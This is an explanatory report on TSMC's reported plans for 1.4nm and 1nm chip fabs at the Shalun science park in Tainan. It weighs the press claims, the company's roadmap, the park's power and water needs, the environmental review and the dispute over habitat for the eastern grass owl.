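# TSMC's planned 1-nanometre-class chip plants at Shalun, Tainan

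## The press reports of 2024 and 2025 and what has been confirmed since

Shalun is a stretch of farmland near the high-speed rail station in Tainan, a city in southern Taiwan. The government plans to build a new campus of the Southern Taiwan Science Park there. Since February 2025, press reports have named it as the place where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) will make its 1.4nm and 1nm generations of chips. TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker. It makes chips designed by other companies, such as Apple and Nvidia.

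The Southern Taiwan Science Park Bureau (the park bureau) is developing the Shalun site. It is overseen by the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a ministry-level body under Wu Cheng-wen. Wu has publicly linked a new science park in Tainan to 1nm chipmaking. When reporters asked TSMC about Shalun in February 2025, the company neither confirmed nor denied the reported plans.

### Fabs, phases and nodes

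A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The most advanced fabs use wafers 12 inches (300mm) across. TSMC builds its large sites in phases, numbered P1, P2 and so on. Each phase is in effect a separate fab, so "six fabs" and "P1 to P6" describe the same plan.

A node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Decades ago, node names roughly matched physical measurements, but today they are labels, so a "1nm fab" is a fab for whatever technology TSMC decides to sell under that name. If every feature on a chip shrank from 2nm to 1.4nm, the same circuit would need about half the area, because (1.4/2)² is 0.49, so about twice as many transistors would fit in the same space. The actual gain in logic density from TSMC's 2nm node to its 1.4nm node is 20% or a little more, according to company figures that 권 (2026) reported in *대만 TSMC, 내년 4월 '1.4나노 반도체' 시험생산...6개월 단축*.

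N2 is the 2nm node. TSMC named later nodes with the letter A, for ångström (a tenth of a nanometre), so A14 is the 1.4nm class and A10 the 1nm class. TSMC stated in its annual report for 2025 that N2 had entered volume production that year as planned. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) noted that A16 has slipped to 2027. The dates for the other nodes come from TSMC's (2026) announcement at its North American technology symposium in April.

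| Node | Class | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2nm | 2025 |
| A16 | 1.6nm | 2027 |
| A14 | 1.4nm | 2028 |
| A13 | 1.3nm | 2029 |
| A12 | 1.2nm | 2029 |
| A10 | 1nm | no date on the roadmap |

TSMC added A13 and A12 to its roadmap in April 2026, filling the gap that earlier press reports had left between A14 and A10. Both are versions of A14 rather than new generations. A13 is a direct shrink that saves 6% of the area, and customers can carry their A14 designs over to it. A12 adds backside power delivery, which moves the wiring that powers the transistors to the back of the wafer and frees the front for signals. The year-by-year roadmap in Wccftech's *TSMC Maps Out A13 “1.3nm” & A12 “1.2nm” Nodes For 2029* (2026) runs to 2029 and does not include A10. So on TSMC's published plans, 1nm production would start in 2030 at the earliest, at Shalun or anywhere else.

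The only press claim of an earlier date comes from the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, which reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC would begin trial production below 1nm in 2029. PC Gamer's *TSMC reportedly plots ultra-advanced sub-1 nm chips* relayed the claim and noted that the chips would not go on sale until 2030 or later. Even if the report is accurate, commercial 1nm chips would not arrive much sooner.

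Newer nodes matter to AI mainly because they use less electricity. TSMC says A14 offers 10 to 15% more speed than N2 at the same power, or 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. By taking the full power saving, an operator with a fixed power supply could run 33 to 43% more computation, counting only the power the logic chips draw. That is a large benefit for companies whose data centres are short of power, and TSMC (2025) first announced A14 as a node to "drive AI transformation forward". AI products do not move to new nodes right away, though. Nvidia's RTX 50 graphics cards use N4, a member of the older 5nm family, and in October 2026 TSMC was still adding 3nm capacity to keep up with orders. AI demand makes a 1nm fab worth planning for, but AI companies may not fill it when it opens.

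### Longtan, Chiayi, Shalun

Shalun is at least the third place to be linked with TSMC's 1nm fab. The first was Longtan, in the north. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 1nm fab in Longtan* (2022) reported that the head of the Hsinchu Science Park Bureau said publicly in December 2022 that TSMC would build a 1nm fab there. TSMC gave up the site after strong local protests, even though the statement had come from the official whose bureau would have supplied the land.

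In January 2024 attention moved to Chiayi, the county north of Tainan. The United Daily News (UDN) group, which publishes the Economic Daily News, cited unnamed sources as saying that TSMC had applied to the park bureau for 100 hectares in the Chiayi science park, 60 for a 1nm fab and 40 for advanced packaging, which joins finished chips and memory into a single module. The report put the cost of the 1nm project at more than NT$1 trillion, about US$32 billion. *TSMC Accelerates Deployment of 1nm Process* (2024), a summary of the UDN story by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, added two circumstantial details. TSMC's construction team had surveyed the Chiayi site in August 2023, and 100 hectares was more than the 88 hectares planned for the park's whole first phase.

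TSMC responded the same day that it was still weighing its options and was not ruling out any location. It said that Taiwan was the hub of its worldwide expansion and that it would keep working with the science park authorities. Taipei Times' *TSMC still eyeing 1nm fab venues following report* (2024) noted that the company did not specify which of Taiwan's three park authorities it was talking to.

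The smaller part of the story, that TSMC would have a packaging site in Chiayi, has proved correct. In July 2026 Wu Cheng-wen announced that the company would build three more packaging plants in the park's second phase, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026). By then, newspapers were placing the 1nm fab elsewhere. UDN's sources seem to have known about a real request for land but to have been wrong, or too early, about what would be built on most of it.

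The Shalun report came in February 2025, again from UDN and again without named sources. Daniel Nenni, who runs the semiconductor forum SemiWiki, posted an English version, *TSMC's 1nm plant is reportedly located in Tainan Shalun Industry*. According to that version, TSMC planned a "Giga-Fab" with room for six 12-inch fabs, which it called "Fab 25" internally, and had proposed to the park bureau that P1 to P3 make 1.4nm chips and P4 to P6 make 1nm chips. If the Central Taiwan Science Park in Taichung handed over land for 1.4nm production, Shalun might instead start with 1nm in the first three fabs and go on to 0.7nm in the last three.

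TSMC replied that choosing a site involved many considerations, that Taiwan was its main base and that it did not rule out any possibility. It had given almost word for word the same answer about Chiayi a year earlier. Chiayi has so far received no 1nm fab, so the answer gives almost no indication of whether TSMC will build at Shalun. Despite the headline, the park bureau confirmed only that it was assessing the feasibility of a park at Shalun and collecting public opinion.

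Later events provide a check on two parts of the UDN story, the project's name and the plan for 1.4nm production. In July 2025 Taipei Times (2025) reported that "Fab 25" was TSMC's designation for four 1.4nm fabs in Taichung, so either UDN's sources had the name wrong or TSMC gave it to another project within months. UDN had also reported that TSMC would drop 1.4nm from Shalun if the Taichung land was handed over, and the Central Taiwan Science Park handed it over in June 2025. If UDN's report was right, 1.4nm production should no longer be expected at Shalun, though articles continue to repeat the original split. That would leave 1nm followed by 0.7nm, and 0.7nm is not on TSMC's roadmap.

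English-language coverage made this one report look like many. Nenni's post is a translation. Clarke, in *TSMC plans for 1nm-capable gigafab in Tainan, says report*, credited every claim about the site to UDN and noted that the paper had not named its sources or given a timetable for construction. Other coverage has been less careful. Wccftech's *Apple Could Unveil Its Sub-1nm Chips In A Few Years*, for example, mentions "the firm's Tainan A10 facility" in passing, as if it were an established site. Half a dozen articles about TSMC's 1nm plant in Tainan may well all rest on the same anonymous sources, so they are best weighed as one report.

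In May 2026 the Economic Daily News, from the same newspaper group as the earlier story, cited supply-chain sources as saying that TSMC might bring 1nm production to the Taichung site earlier than expected. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Upgrades Central Taiwan 28/22nm Fab to 4nm* (2026) relayed the report. The two stories are compatible, since TSMC usually makes an important node at more than one site, but the May report weakens the idea that 1nm production is tied to Shalun.

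### What people have said on the record

The most important statement so far came from Wu Cheng-wen, who told chip engineers at the IEEE Asian Solid-State Circuits Conference on 2 November 2026 that the government planned a very large science park in Tainan and expected to break ground in 2027. *中国台湾地区拟在台南建设大型科学园区，因应 1nm 晶圆厂建设需求* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the need for 1nm fabs as the park's main purpose. The Taiwanese newspaper 台灣大紀元 put it a little more loosely in its headline, *南科擴建園區 預留1奈米製程空間* (2026), which describes the park expansion as reserving space for the 1nm process.

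The IT之家 article may be unreliable on details, since it dates A13 and A12 to 2028, a year earlier than TSMC does. It also does not name Shalun, but Wu very likely meant the Shalun park, because that is the large new Tainan campus Wu's council is planning.

Wu's remark is better evidence than anything UDN printed. He spoke publicly under his own name, and his council supervises the bureaus that handle applications for science park land, so he is in a position to know what TSMC has asked for. But reserving space for TSMC does not commit the company to using it. The head of the Hsinchu bureau was also just as well placed in 2022, and he spoke more definitely about Longtan than Wu did about Tainan.

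In June 2026 Wu Chun-shan (吳春山), chairman of the construction company 麗明營造, went further than the minister. He said that his firm had already taken on contracts for TSMC's plant in the Shalun park and for another belonging to the electronics maker Delta. Work had not begun but "should start very soon", he told 張 (2026), in *台積電真的要來了！ 營造大老鬆口南科沙崙最新進度*, an article for the property section of the news site ETtoday. If he is right, TSMC has gone well beyond considering the site. But "very soon" is hard to reconcile with the timetable in the same article, which has the environmental review ending only in the third quarter of 2027. Contractors also like to be associated with TSMC, and property journalists like to report such connections. The claim might refer to preliminary work or to an understanding about future work. It is worth noting, but it would be much stronger evidence if TSMC had repeated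 it.

TSMC's own public statements about expansion in Taiwan have focused on other places. In July 2025 its chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of 11 new wafer fabs and four packaging plants over the next several years, and he named the science parks in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung as the sites for 2nm.

A commitment of money to the Shalun site remains unconfirmed. Large investments at TSMC need the approval of its board. When rumours spread in September 2026 that the company would build in Texas, Wu said that only the board could decide and announce such a thing, according to 三立新聞網's *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區* (2026). In its February 2025 article, UDN mentioned a board meeting later that month, but it expected the directors to approve a project in Pingtung, at the southern tip of the island. In their reported remarks, neither Wu in November 2026 nor the builder in June mentioned a board decision on Shalun.

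### TSMC's other projects in Tainan

TSMC is already building a good deal in Tainan, all of it in or beside the existing science park, which is in a different part of the city from Shalun. This work is easily mistaken for the start of the Shalun project.

The best-documented project is a fab on 15.46 hectares in Development Block A. TSMC's proposal went online for public comment on 12 February 2026 as part of an environmental review. Taipei Times reported that construction would start later that year and finish in 2028, that about 8 hectares would hold production buildings and equipment, and that the plant would employ about 1,400 people. TSMC did not specify which process node the plant would use.

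On 9 June 2026 the company signed a 50-year agreement with the Tainan city government for the right to build on 22 plots in Anding District. *展現極致「台南速度」 台積電與台南專案地上權簽約奠定全球晶圓生產領先地位* (黃, 2026) places these plots in Block A. The 15.46-hectare fab in the earlier environmental filing is also in Block A, so the filing and the agreement almost certainly concern the same project, although news coverage tends to treat them separately.

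TSMC is also building a new 3nm fab in the existing park, with volume production due in the first half of 2027. On 15 October 2026 it announced another for Tainan, due in the first half of 2028. It is unclear whether this second fab is the one in Anding. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) treats them as different plants and describes the Anding one as a 2nm fab already under construction. But 三立新聞網's *黃偉哲曝努力過程* (2026) reported that Tainan's mayor, Huang Wei-che, mentioned the Anding land when explaining how the city had prepared for the added 3nm fab. The dates don't settle the question, because a fab finished early in 2028 could just about start production by the middle of that year. Evertiq's account is more explicit, but TSMC named no node in its filing, so relying heavily on that account would be rash.

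The answer does not matter much for Shalun, since neither 2nm nor 3nm is the technology reported for that site. The Anding project is more useful as a comparison. TSMC filed its own environmental documents there in February, a company vice-president signed for the land in June, and building had begun by October. At Shalun the government is still preparing the land, and TSMC has no finished plot on which to take these steps.

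## The land, power and water the site would need

The published figures for Shalun are forecasts for a whole science park, including roads, ponds and other companies' plants as well as whatever TSMC builds. No 1nm fab exists yet, so nobody has measured how much power or water one uses.

### The land

The park would cover 531 hectares, Yeh Chun-hsien, head of the National Development Council (NDC), the government's planning agency, said on 18 September 2025. The council approved the NSTC's NT$122.7 billion (US$4.07 billion) plan for the site that day. The park bureau's operating fund is to pay for it in yearly instalments, according to Pan and Kao (2025), in *NDC approves NT$122.7 billion science park expansion plan in Tainan*. Yeh expected the finished park to produce goods worth NT$2.24 trillion a year and provide about 35,000 jobs.

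The site is Taiwan Sugar Corporation's Shalun farm. The government plans to acquire the land only after the land-use and environmental reviews, which it hopes to finish by the end of 2027. It would then buy land, build roads and pipes, and let companies build factories, all at the same time. Taiwan Sugar's land should be easier to acquire than private farms and houses, because the state owns the company.

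Lin Chien-cheng (林健正), a retired professor who attended a public meeting on the project in September 2026, put the industrial zone at about 250 hectares, less than half of the park, according to 黃文博 (2026), *林健正教授偕里民參加南科四期範疇界定會議*. The other 280 hectares or so must hold roads, flood-detention ponds, green space and shared facilities. Environmental reviewers at the meeting supported leaving about 11 hectares undeveloped for an endangered owl. Planners had intended to use that land for a car park and a waste-recycling centre, so leaving it undeveloped would reduce the space for fabs little or not at all.

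The industrial zone would have plenty of room for the six fabs that UDN reported. TSMC's third fab in Kaohsiung, the city south of Tainan, has a site of about 17 hectares, slightly larger than the one in Anding. Six sites that size would cover about 102 hectares, or two-fifths of the zone. Even if each 1nm fab needed twice as much land, all six would fit, with about 45 hectares left for other companies.

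### The electricity forecast

The park's long-term power demand is forecast at 2.7 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts), or 23.7 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) a year. That is more than New Taipei, Taiwan's most populous city, uses, according to a report for the public broadcaster PTS by 林 and 吳 (2026), *南科沙崙園區需經二階環評 環境部明辦範疇界定會議*. Environmental groups publicised the numbers at a press conference on 17 September 2026, citing the latest data on the project. Cheng Hsiu-jung (鄭秀絨), who heads the park bureau, did not dispute the numbers in her reported response to the groups' criticisms, so they probably come from the bureau's planning documents.

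PTS reported that power demand would "rise to" 2.7 GW, which could mean either that planners have raised an earlier forecast or that demand will grow as the park fills.

A constant load of 2.7 GW would use 23.65 TWh over the 8,760 hours of a year, so whoever calculated the annual figure seems to have assumed full load day and night. That is not unreasonable for a single fab. In June 2024, when the Kaohsiung city government approved the environmental assessment for TSMC's third fab there, Taiwan News reported a planned peak load of 0.21 GW and annual use of about 1.8 TWh, which is 98% of what the fab would use at constant peak load. But a park also has offices, laboratories and warehouses that use less power at night, and its companies will not all reach their peaks at the same time. At an average load of 85%, Shalun would use about 20 TWh a year.

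Shalun would need about 13 times as much electricity as the Kaohsiung fab. If TSMC built six fabs there and they used all of that power, each would draw 0.45 GW, more than twice as much as the Kaohsiung fab.

The third fab is one of five that TSMC has built or is building in Kaohsiung's Nanzih park. *南科楠梓園區都計變更案通過* (李祖東, 2026) gives the official forecasts for that park as 182.57 hectares, about NT$960 billion of output a year and about 6,600 jobs. Dividing these by five gives rough figures per fab to compare with the plan for Shalun.

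| | Shalun park | Per fab in Kaohsiung | Number of such fabs that would match Shalun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total park area | 531 ha | 37 ha | 15 |
| Annual output | NT$2,240 billion | NT$192 billion | 12 |
| Peak power | 2.7 GW | 0.21 GW | 13 |
| Jobs | 35,000 | 1,320 | 27 |

The power and output forecasts each correspond to 12 or 13 fabs like Kaohsiung's, about double the number in the UDN story. Later fabs may well use more power and make more expensive chips, which alone could explain the gap. Fabs employ few people for their size, though, and six staffed like Kaohsiung's would account for only about 8,000 of the 35,000 forecast jobs. The planners must be expecting many other employers, some of which will also use a lot of electricity. PTS described the park as land for TSMC's 1nm and later fabs, and TSMC may turn out to be by far the largest user, but the 2.7 GW is not a forecast of TSMC's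 demand alone.

### The dispute over the Hsinta power station

Environmental groups expect the park to depend at first on state-owned Taipower's Hsinta power station in Kaohsiung. Three new gas-fired units there add nearly 3.9 GW of capacity, according to 陳's *評估南台灣水電配置對半導體S廊帶的衝擊* (2026).

The groups' main objection is air pollution. They argue that Shalun and TSMC's fabs at Nanzih would together keep Hsinta's gas units running at full capacity, and that Taipower would then struggle to retire five older gas units on schedule. Those five have been running for nearly 30 years. Tang Lin-hsiang (湯琳翔) of the Environmental Rights Foundation said that this would affect the air in Kaohsiung and neighbouring Pingtung County, both south of Tainan.

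The old units could plausibly stay on. Five fabs at 0.21 GW each would draw 1.05 GW, and adding Shalun's 2.7 GW brings the total to 3.75 GW, almost everything the three new units can produce. Kaohsiung's homes and other factories would then need power from other sources. But the park would take years to reach 2.7 GW, and Taipower can build or connect other plants in the meantime. The old units are more likely to stay on if Shalun fills quickly and new power stations run late.

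Taipower wants to build two more gas units, totalling 2.8 GW, at one such power station, Hsinta, on about 26 hectares where it used to store coal. On 7 September 2026, a panel reviewing the project's environmental impact told Taipower to submit more material by the end of the year (自由時報, 2026, *興達電廠二期改建環評初審 需在年底前補件再審*). Some residents want better precautions after a gas explosion at the station in 2025. Others resent Taipower's demand that local groups sign a pledge not to protest if they want its subsidies. On paper, the two units would cover all of Shalun's demand, but the stated reason for building them is growing demand from Kaohsiung's own science park and households, so their output cannot be assumed to be available to Shalun.

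The groups also worry about the grid. Huang Ching-ting (黃靖庭) of Citizen of the Earth, an environmental foundation, said such a large load would make it less stable. Ko Chien-yu (柯建佑), from a climate policy association, was concerned about the cost of the new lines and other equipment, which ordinary customers could end up paying through their bills. The groups pointed out that Google and other technology companies in the United States promised in 2026 to pay for the infrastructure their new demand requires.

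Cheng replied that Taipower had agreed to the park's power plan. This offers some reassurance about supply, since Taipower would have to deliver the electricity and would take much of the blame for any shortage. It does not answer the objections about pollution and cost, because Taipower could meet the demand by keeping old gas units open and spreading the expense over all its customers. A commitment from TSMC and the other tenants to pay for their own grid connections would address at least the cost objection.

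### Renewable energy targets

The park bureau aims for renewables to supply 45% of the park's electricity by 2040 and 100% by 2050. TSMC has promised to reach 100% by 2040. Cheng told PTS that the bureau was following the rules in the government's policy-level environmental assessment, and that it would be even better if TSMC was more ambitious.

The environmental groups called the bureau's targets too passive, and the 2040 target of 45% renewable electricity would require very little of tenants other than TSMC. Six fabs with Kaohsiung's power demand would use 1.26 GW, or 47% of the park's total. If TSMC kept its promise at Shalun, the park would meet the target even if no other tenant bought any renewable electricity.

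At full demand, the 45% renewable share would be about 10.7 TWh a year. The bureau says it will put solar panels on factory and office roofs, save energy and help tenants buy power from rooftop, community and citizen-owned solar projects elsewhere in Tainan. *臺南海水淡化廠工程(第一期)*, prepared for Taiwan's Water Resources Agency (2023) for the design of a desalination plant in Tainan, uses a conservative estimate of 1,000 kW of panels per hectare of roof. At that density, panels over the entire 250-hectare industrial zone would produce 250 MW in full sun, less than a tenth of the park's demand, and nothing at night. Nearly all of the renewable power would have to come from outside the park, and TSMC will also be looking for more of it for its other fabs in Taiwan.

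### Water

Tainan's city government aims to supply the park with 33,000 tonnes a day of reclaimed water, which is household sewage treated for industrial use. The water would come from a second phase of the Rende reclamation plant. *臺南仁德二期再生水促參案招商 每日3.3萬噸產水量助攻沙崙產業發展* (莊, 2026) reports that the city presented the project to potential investors on 6 November 2026 and estimated its cost at about NT$6.03 billion, including a sewer for the park's wastewater and a pipeline to deliver the reclaimed water. Deliveries would begin in 2031 and increase in stages, so a fab that opened at Shalun before then would have to start on tap water.

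The second phase would be about four times the size of the existing plant, which supplies 8,000 tonnes a day through an unusual water swap. The city organised the swap between TSMC and the chemical company Chi Mei instead of laying a pipeline to TSMC. 游 (2026), in *貫徹永續循環經濟政策，臺南市仁德再生水廠榮獲2026建築園冶獎，開創全國首座「以水換水」新典範*, put the saving on pipes at about NT$1.7 billion. Presumably Chi Mei uses the reclaimed water and TSMC receives the ordinary supply that Chi Mei gives up.

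A supply of 33,000 tonnes of water a day would probably not be enough for six fabs. At Nanzih, Kaohsiung plans to have more than 105,000 tonnes of reclaimed water a day available by the end of 2030, or about 21,000 for each of TSMC's five fabs. At that rate, six fabs at Shalun would need 126,000 tonnes a day. Kaohsiung may be planning generously. In 2024 the head of its water bureau described a target of 110,000 tonnes as far more than the three fabs then planned would use. But 33,000 tonnes would be enough at Shalun only if each fab used no more than 5,500 tonnes a day, about a quarter of the Nanzih figure.

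TSMC could cover part of the water shortfall by commissioning a plant at Shalun to recycle the park's own wastewater. The engineering company CTCI built one for TSMC at the existing science park in Tainan, which turns mixed industrial wastewater into water pure enough for making chips. *中鼎深耕水處理領域打造多元水資源典範*, by three CTCI engineers (李, 蘇 and 黃, 2026), gives that plant's output as 20,000 tonnes a day, with an expansion to 30,000 planned. Together with reclaimed water from the city, the system supplies 67,000 tonnes a day.

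Plants elsewhere in Tainan could supply the site with only part of the city's reclaimed water capacity. *安平再生水廠二期擴建工程動土 預計116年7月完成通水* (莊, 2026) reports that the city expects this capacity to grow from 61,000 tonnes a day to 136,000 in 2031 and 175,000 in 2043. But the planned total already includes the second phase at Rende, and chip plants in the existing park use much of the current supply.

The site would have to take any water that reclaimed supplies can't cover from the public mains, which draw mainly on reservoirs. Tainan's farmers also depend on its three important reservoirs, Zengwen, Wushantou and Nanhua. Southern Taiwan gets about nine times as much rain in its wet season as in its dry season, so a summer without typhoons can leave the reservoirs short for months. In 2020, for the first time in 56 years, no typhoon made landfall during the season. The authorities stopped irrigating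 large areas of rice and reduced mains pressure. In another year like that, some of Shalun's tap water would be water that farms would otherwise have used.

Desalination does not depend on rain. The Water Resources Agency plans a plant on old salt fields in Tainan's Jiangjun District that would produce 100,000 tonnes a day, and its 2023 schedule had the first phase finished in April 2029. The water will go into the public supply, so Shalun would get at most a share. The NDC approved a second plant of the same size, in Chiayi, on 19 November 2026, and it should start producing in 2032, according to *搶救南科嘉義用水！首座大型海淡BOT案過關 2032年起日供用水10萬噸* (張, 2026). That plant is meant for Chiayi, including its science park, but Shalun might benefit a little because Chiayi now receives water from Tainan and would need less of it.

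Desalination would use little electricity compared with the park itself. 朱 (2026) reported in *第三座海淡廠環評通過，首見要求鹵水回收再利用* that the environmental filings for Taiwan's three large desalination plants give a figure of 4 to 4.5 kWh a tonne. At the higher figure, desalinating 100,000 tonnes a day takes 450,000 kWh, which is a steady load of about 19 MW, or roughly 0.7% of the park's 2.7 GW. The Tainan plant's design implies a similar load of about 17 MW, since its engineers allowed for 1,720 kW of solar panels to meet a promise of 10% of the plant's capacity.

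Money is more of an obstacle. Desalinated water costs about NT$30 a tonne to produce, and the public tariff recovers only a third of that. A plant producing 100,000 tonnes a day would lose about NT$2 million daily, or NT$730 million a year. The Water Resources Agency has talked of charging the companies that use the water a higher price, but 朱 doubts it can, because nobody can tell which customer received the water once it is in the mains.

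## Government approvals, the environmental review and the timetable

The Shalun park is partway through its environmental review. Until the review ends, the government cannot permit development there and, under its own plan, will not acquire the land.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NDC approval of the park plan | Done | 18 September 2025 |
| Cabinet approval of the park plan | Unclear | Unclear |
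| Environmental review, first stage | Done | May 2026 |
| Environmental review, second stage | Under way | Target: end of 2027 |
| Land-use change | Still to come | Target: end of 2027 |
| Land acquisition | Still to come | After both reviews |
| Roads, pipes and other site works | Still to come | 2027 or 2028 |
| TSMC's own permits | Still to come | No date |

### What the Cabinet has approved

In January 2025 the Cabinet approved a "Southern Silicon Valley" project, which Chung and Chin describe in *Cabinet okays ‘Southern Silicon Valley’ project* as a plan to link science parks and technology centres across Chiayi County, Tainan, Kaohsiung and Pingtung. The Shalun park still needed separate approval. The NDC approved the park plan only that September, and the plan then still had to go to the Cabinet, Taipei Times reported.

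It is unclear whether the Cabinet has since approved it. It probably has, because the park bureau had put the project before environmental reviewers by the following May, and an agency is unlikely to go that far without the government's backing. But this is only an inference, and it doesn't show the terms of any approval. By contrast, the bureau can cite a date and document number for the approval of its park at Nanzih in Kaohsiung. The minutes of a land hearing there record that the Cabinet approved the plan on 14 July 2023 and a revised version, meant to add capacity for AI chips, on 23 July 2025.

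### The two stages of the environmental review

In Taiwan, an environmental review begins with a statement in which the developer, here the park bureau, describes the likely effects of its project. A committee of officials and outside experts can then approve the project, usually with conditions, or reject it. If the committee thinks the project may seriously affect the environment, the review goes to a second stage.

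The Shalun park went to the second stage of environmental review in May 2026. PTS reported that the park's size was the reason, and its headline on 27 May also mentioned campaigners' fears for the habitat of the eastern grass owl.

The second stage takes longer, mainly because the developer has to do new studies and the public gets more chances to object. According to a flow chart from Taichung's environmental bureau, the developer first puts its statement online for at least 30 days and holds a public briefing. Residents and government agencies then have 15 days to send written comments. One or more scoping meetings are held next to settle which effects and alternatives the developer must study, and the environmental authority has to publish the agreed scope within 30 days of settling it. After that, the developer writes a draft assessment, which goes through a public hearing and further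 review before the authority announces its conclusion.

The Ministry of Environment scheduled Shalun's scoping meeting for 18 September 2026. Lin Chien-cheng, the retired professor who attended with residents and more than a dozen neighbourhood wardens, gave the fullest account of it. He told 黃文博 that reviewers supported leaving the site of the planned car park and waste-recycling centre, about 11 hectares, undeveloped for the owls. He evidently expected another meeting, because he also asked the NSTC for a report on owl habitat before then.

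Lin wants the park to go ahead, with TSMC at the centre of a chip and AI cluster, and he thanked the head of the park bureau for listening, so he had little reason to exaggerate the reviewers' criticism. As a campaigner for the owls, though, he may have been too ready to interpret their remarks as a concession. The reviewers' support at the meeting was not binding, and almost six weeks later the bureau was still promising only to assess leaving the 11 hectares alone as one of its alternatives.

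### The dispute over the grass owl

The eastern grass owl nests on the ground. Taiwan may have fewer than 300 of them. Campaigners have filmed owls flying low over the grass of the Shalun farm at night, hunting for mice.

The environmental groups' main complaint is that the owls would, by their calculation, lose 263 hectares of habitat, while the bureau's plan keeps or provides 138 hectares of grassland inside and outside the park (吳, 2026, *批南科4期開發案霸凌草鴞 環團籲劃設保育區*). At a press conference on 28 October 2026, Huang Huan-chang (黃煥彰) of a research association at Tainan Community University called this "bullying" the owls and objected that the replacement land was fragmented as well as too small.

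The NSTC gave a larger figure in September 2025, when it said the park would preserve 175 hectares, according to *Trouble in the Nest?* on the environmental news site e-info. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 138 hectares are only grassland, while the NSTC was presenting its plan for all of the park's green space. Green space can include trees and ponds, which are of little use to a bird that nests in grass. The plan may also have changed in the year between the two figures.

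Leaving the 11 hectares undeveloped would only reduce the loss to 252 hectares and raise the amount kept to 149, which would still leave a gap of 103 hectares. The campaigners care about this land because the owls use it so much. Chao Jui-kuang (晁瑞光), a researcher at the same association, said an owl had appeared there almost every day for two months and probably had a nest. This should be the easiest demand for the bureau to accept, since a car park can go somewhere else.

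On the larger issue, the bureau replied that it would adjust the plan but had to protect other species too. The farm has woodland as well as grassland, and the bureau's deputy head, Li Hsin-chang (李信昌), said he hoped to find a balance between the owls and the other species. That is reasonable, because planting or keeping trees helps woodland birds but harms the owls. However, the bureau is balancing the species' needs only on the land left after it has laid out the industrial zone, which does not explain why the total area of habitat should shrink so much.

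Lin and others at the scoping meeting proposed a way to provide more grassland without giving up industrial land. They would join about 42 hectares of former Taiwan Sugar pasture on the park's southern side to the company's Shenkengzi farm, which has about 110 hectares of planted forest, to make a continuous "grass owl prairie" of more than 150 hectares. Converting all the forest to grassland would close most of the gap that campaigners complain about, but Lin suggested converting only part of it, gradually. Each hectare converted would also remove trees from species that the bureau says it has to protect. Still, one large block should suit the owls better than the scattered pieces in the present plan.

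Owls can tolerate industry nearby. 戴 (2026) reported in *《原來草鴞這麼近》系列01* that a pair raised chicks on an empty plot no more than 30 metres from a main road in Kaohsiung's Hofa industrial park. Grassland beside the Shalun fabs might therefore be worth keeping, even with lorries going past. But the Hofa owls nested there because nobody had yet built on the plot, so the case doesn't support building over places where owls already live.

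At TSMC's shareholders' meeting in June 2026, C.C. Wei reportedly said he hoped the species' population would grow to 400, an increase of at least a third. The campaigners doubt that this is possible under the present plan for Shalun.

In August 2026 TSMC joined a meeting about managing some 150 hectares of owl habitat along the Gaoping River, south of Tainan. The Forestry and Nature Conservation Agency, which convened the meeting, has recorded 19 breeding pairs in the river basin. It is working with other agencies and private companies to restore grassland there, stop illegal netting, cut firebreaks and catch stray dogs. If this succeeds, the national total could rise and Wei's hope could come true even as the Shalun owls lose most of their grassland. TSMC would do more for the Shalun owls by telling the bureau that it does not need the disputed land.

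### Dates for construction and production

Officials have given target dates for the reviews and the start of work on the park, but not for the first chips. The dates come from people with different kinds of knowledge, and some conflict.

| Event | Date given | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review ends | Third quarter of 2027 | ETtoday, June 2026 |
| Environmental and land-use reviews end | By the end of 2027 | Officials, September 2025 |
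| Land acquisition, site works and factory building | After those reviews | Officials, September 2025 |
| Work on the park starts | 2027 | Wu Cheng-wen, November 2026 |
| Work on TSMC's plant starts | "Very soon" | A building contractor, June 2026 |
| Reclaimed water arrives | From 2031 | Tainan city government, November 2026 |
| First chips | None | |

Wu's date is hard to reconcile with the plan the NDC approved. If the reviews run to the end of 2027 and the government acquires the land only afterwards, site works will start in 2028. Wu could still be right if the environmental review ends in the third quarter, as ETtoday reported, and the land-use approval and the deal with Taiwan Sugar follow within weeks. He may also have meant something less than full construction. 台灣大紀元 used the word "launch" in a headline, which could mean a ceremony or an administrative step.

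The plan for Shalun allows companies to build their plants while the site works continue, as at Nanzih. TSMC expects its fourth and fifth fabs at Nanzih to be operating from the fourth quarter of 2027, while the main roads linking that park to the motorway are due only at the end of 2028.

Nanzih is also the best guide to how long building takes. The news site Newtalk reports that TSMC started work on those two fabs in August 2025 and that they will take 26 to 28 months from groundbreaking to operation. If TSMC broke ground at Shalun in January 2028 and built at the same pace, its first fab there would open in the spring of 2030. But a first fab on a new site usually takes longer than a fourth or fifth. The first Nanzih fab got its building permit in September 2022 and was in volume production by August 2026, just under four years later. At that pace, a Shalun fab with a permit in January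 2028 would be in volume production by the end of 2031.

Production at Shalun in 2030 or 2031 is therefore plausible if the government meets its targets. That would be early enough for 1nm, which TSMC's roadmap does not schedule before 2030. But if the reviews took even one extra year, the first fab would open in 2031 or 2032, and TSMC might by then have started 1nm production elsewhere, such as in Taichung.

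### How TSMC started early in Kaohsiung

Nanzih's official approvals alone suggest a slow timetable for Shalun. The Cabinet approved the Nanzih park in July 2023, and the park bureau held its first two public hearings on land acquisition in August and November 2025. Kaohsiung's planning committee passed the zoning on 20 August 2026, 37 months after the Cabinet's approval, and the Interior Ministry still had to review it. If Shalun took the same time from the NDC's approval, it would get its zoning in October 2028 at the earliest.

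TSMC did not wait for the zoning at Nanzih before it started building. The city government had used a law on industrial development to open its own 29.83-hectare block on the site of an old oil refinery. City officials held a public meeting on the block's environmental statement on 5 November 2021, and TSMC had its building permit ten months later. The national government then took over developing the whole park. By the time the city committee voted on the zoning, the first fab was already making chips. Nanzih's slow paperwork is therefore poor evidence that Shalun will be late, although it shows how long the ordinary route can take when there is little pressure to hurry.

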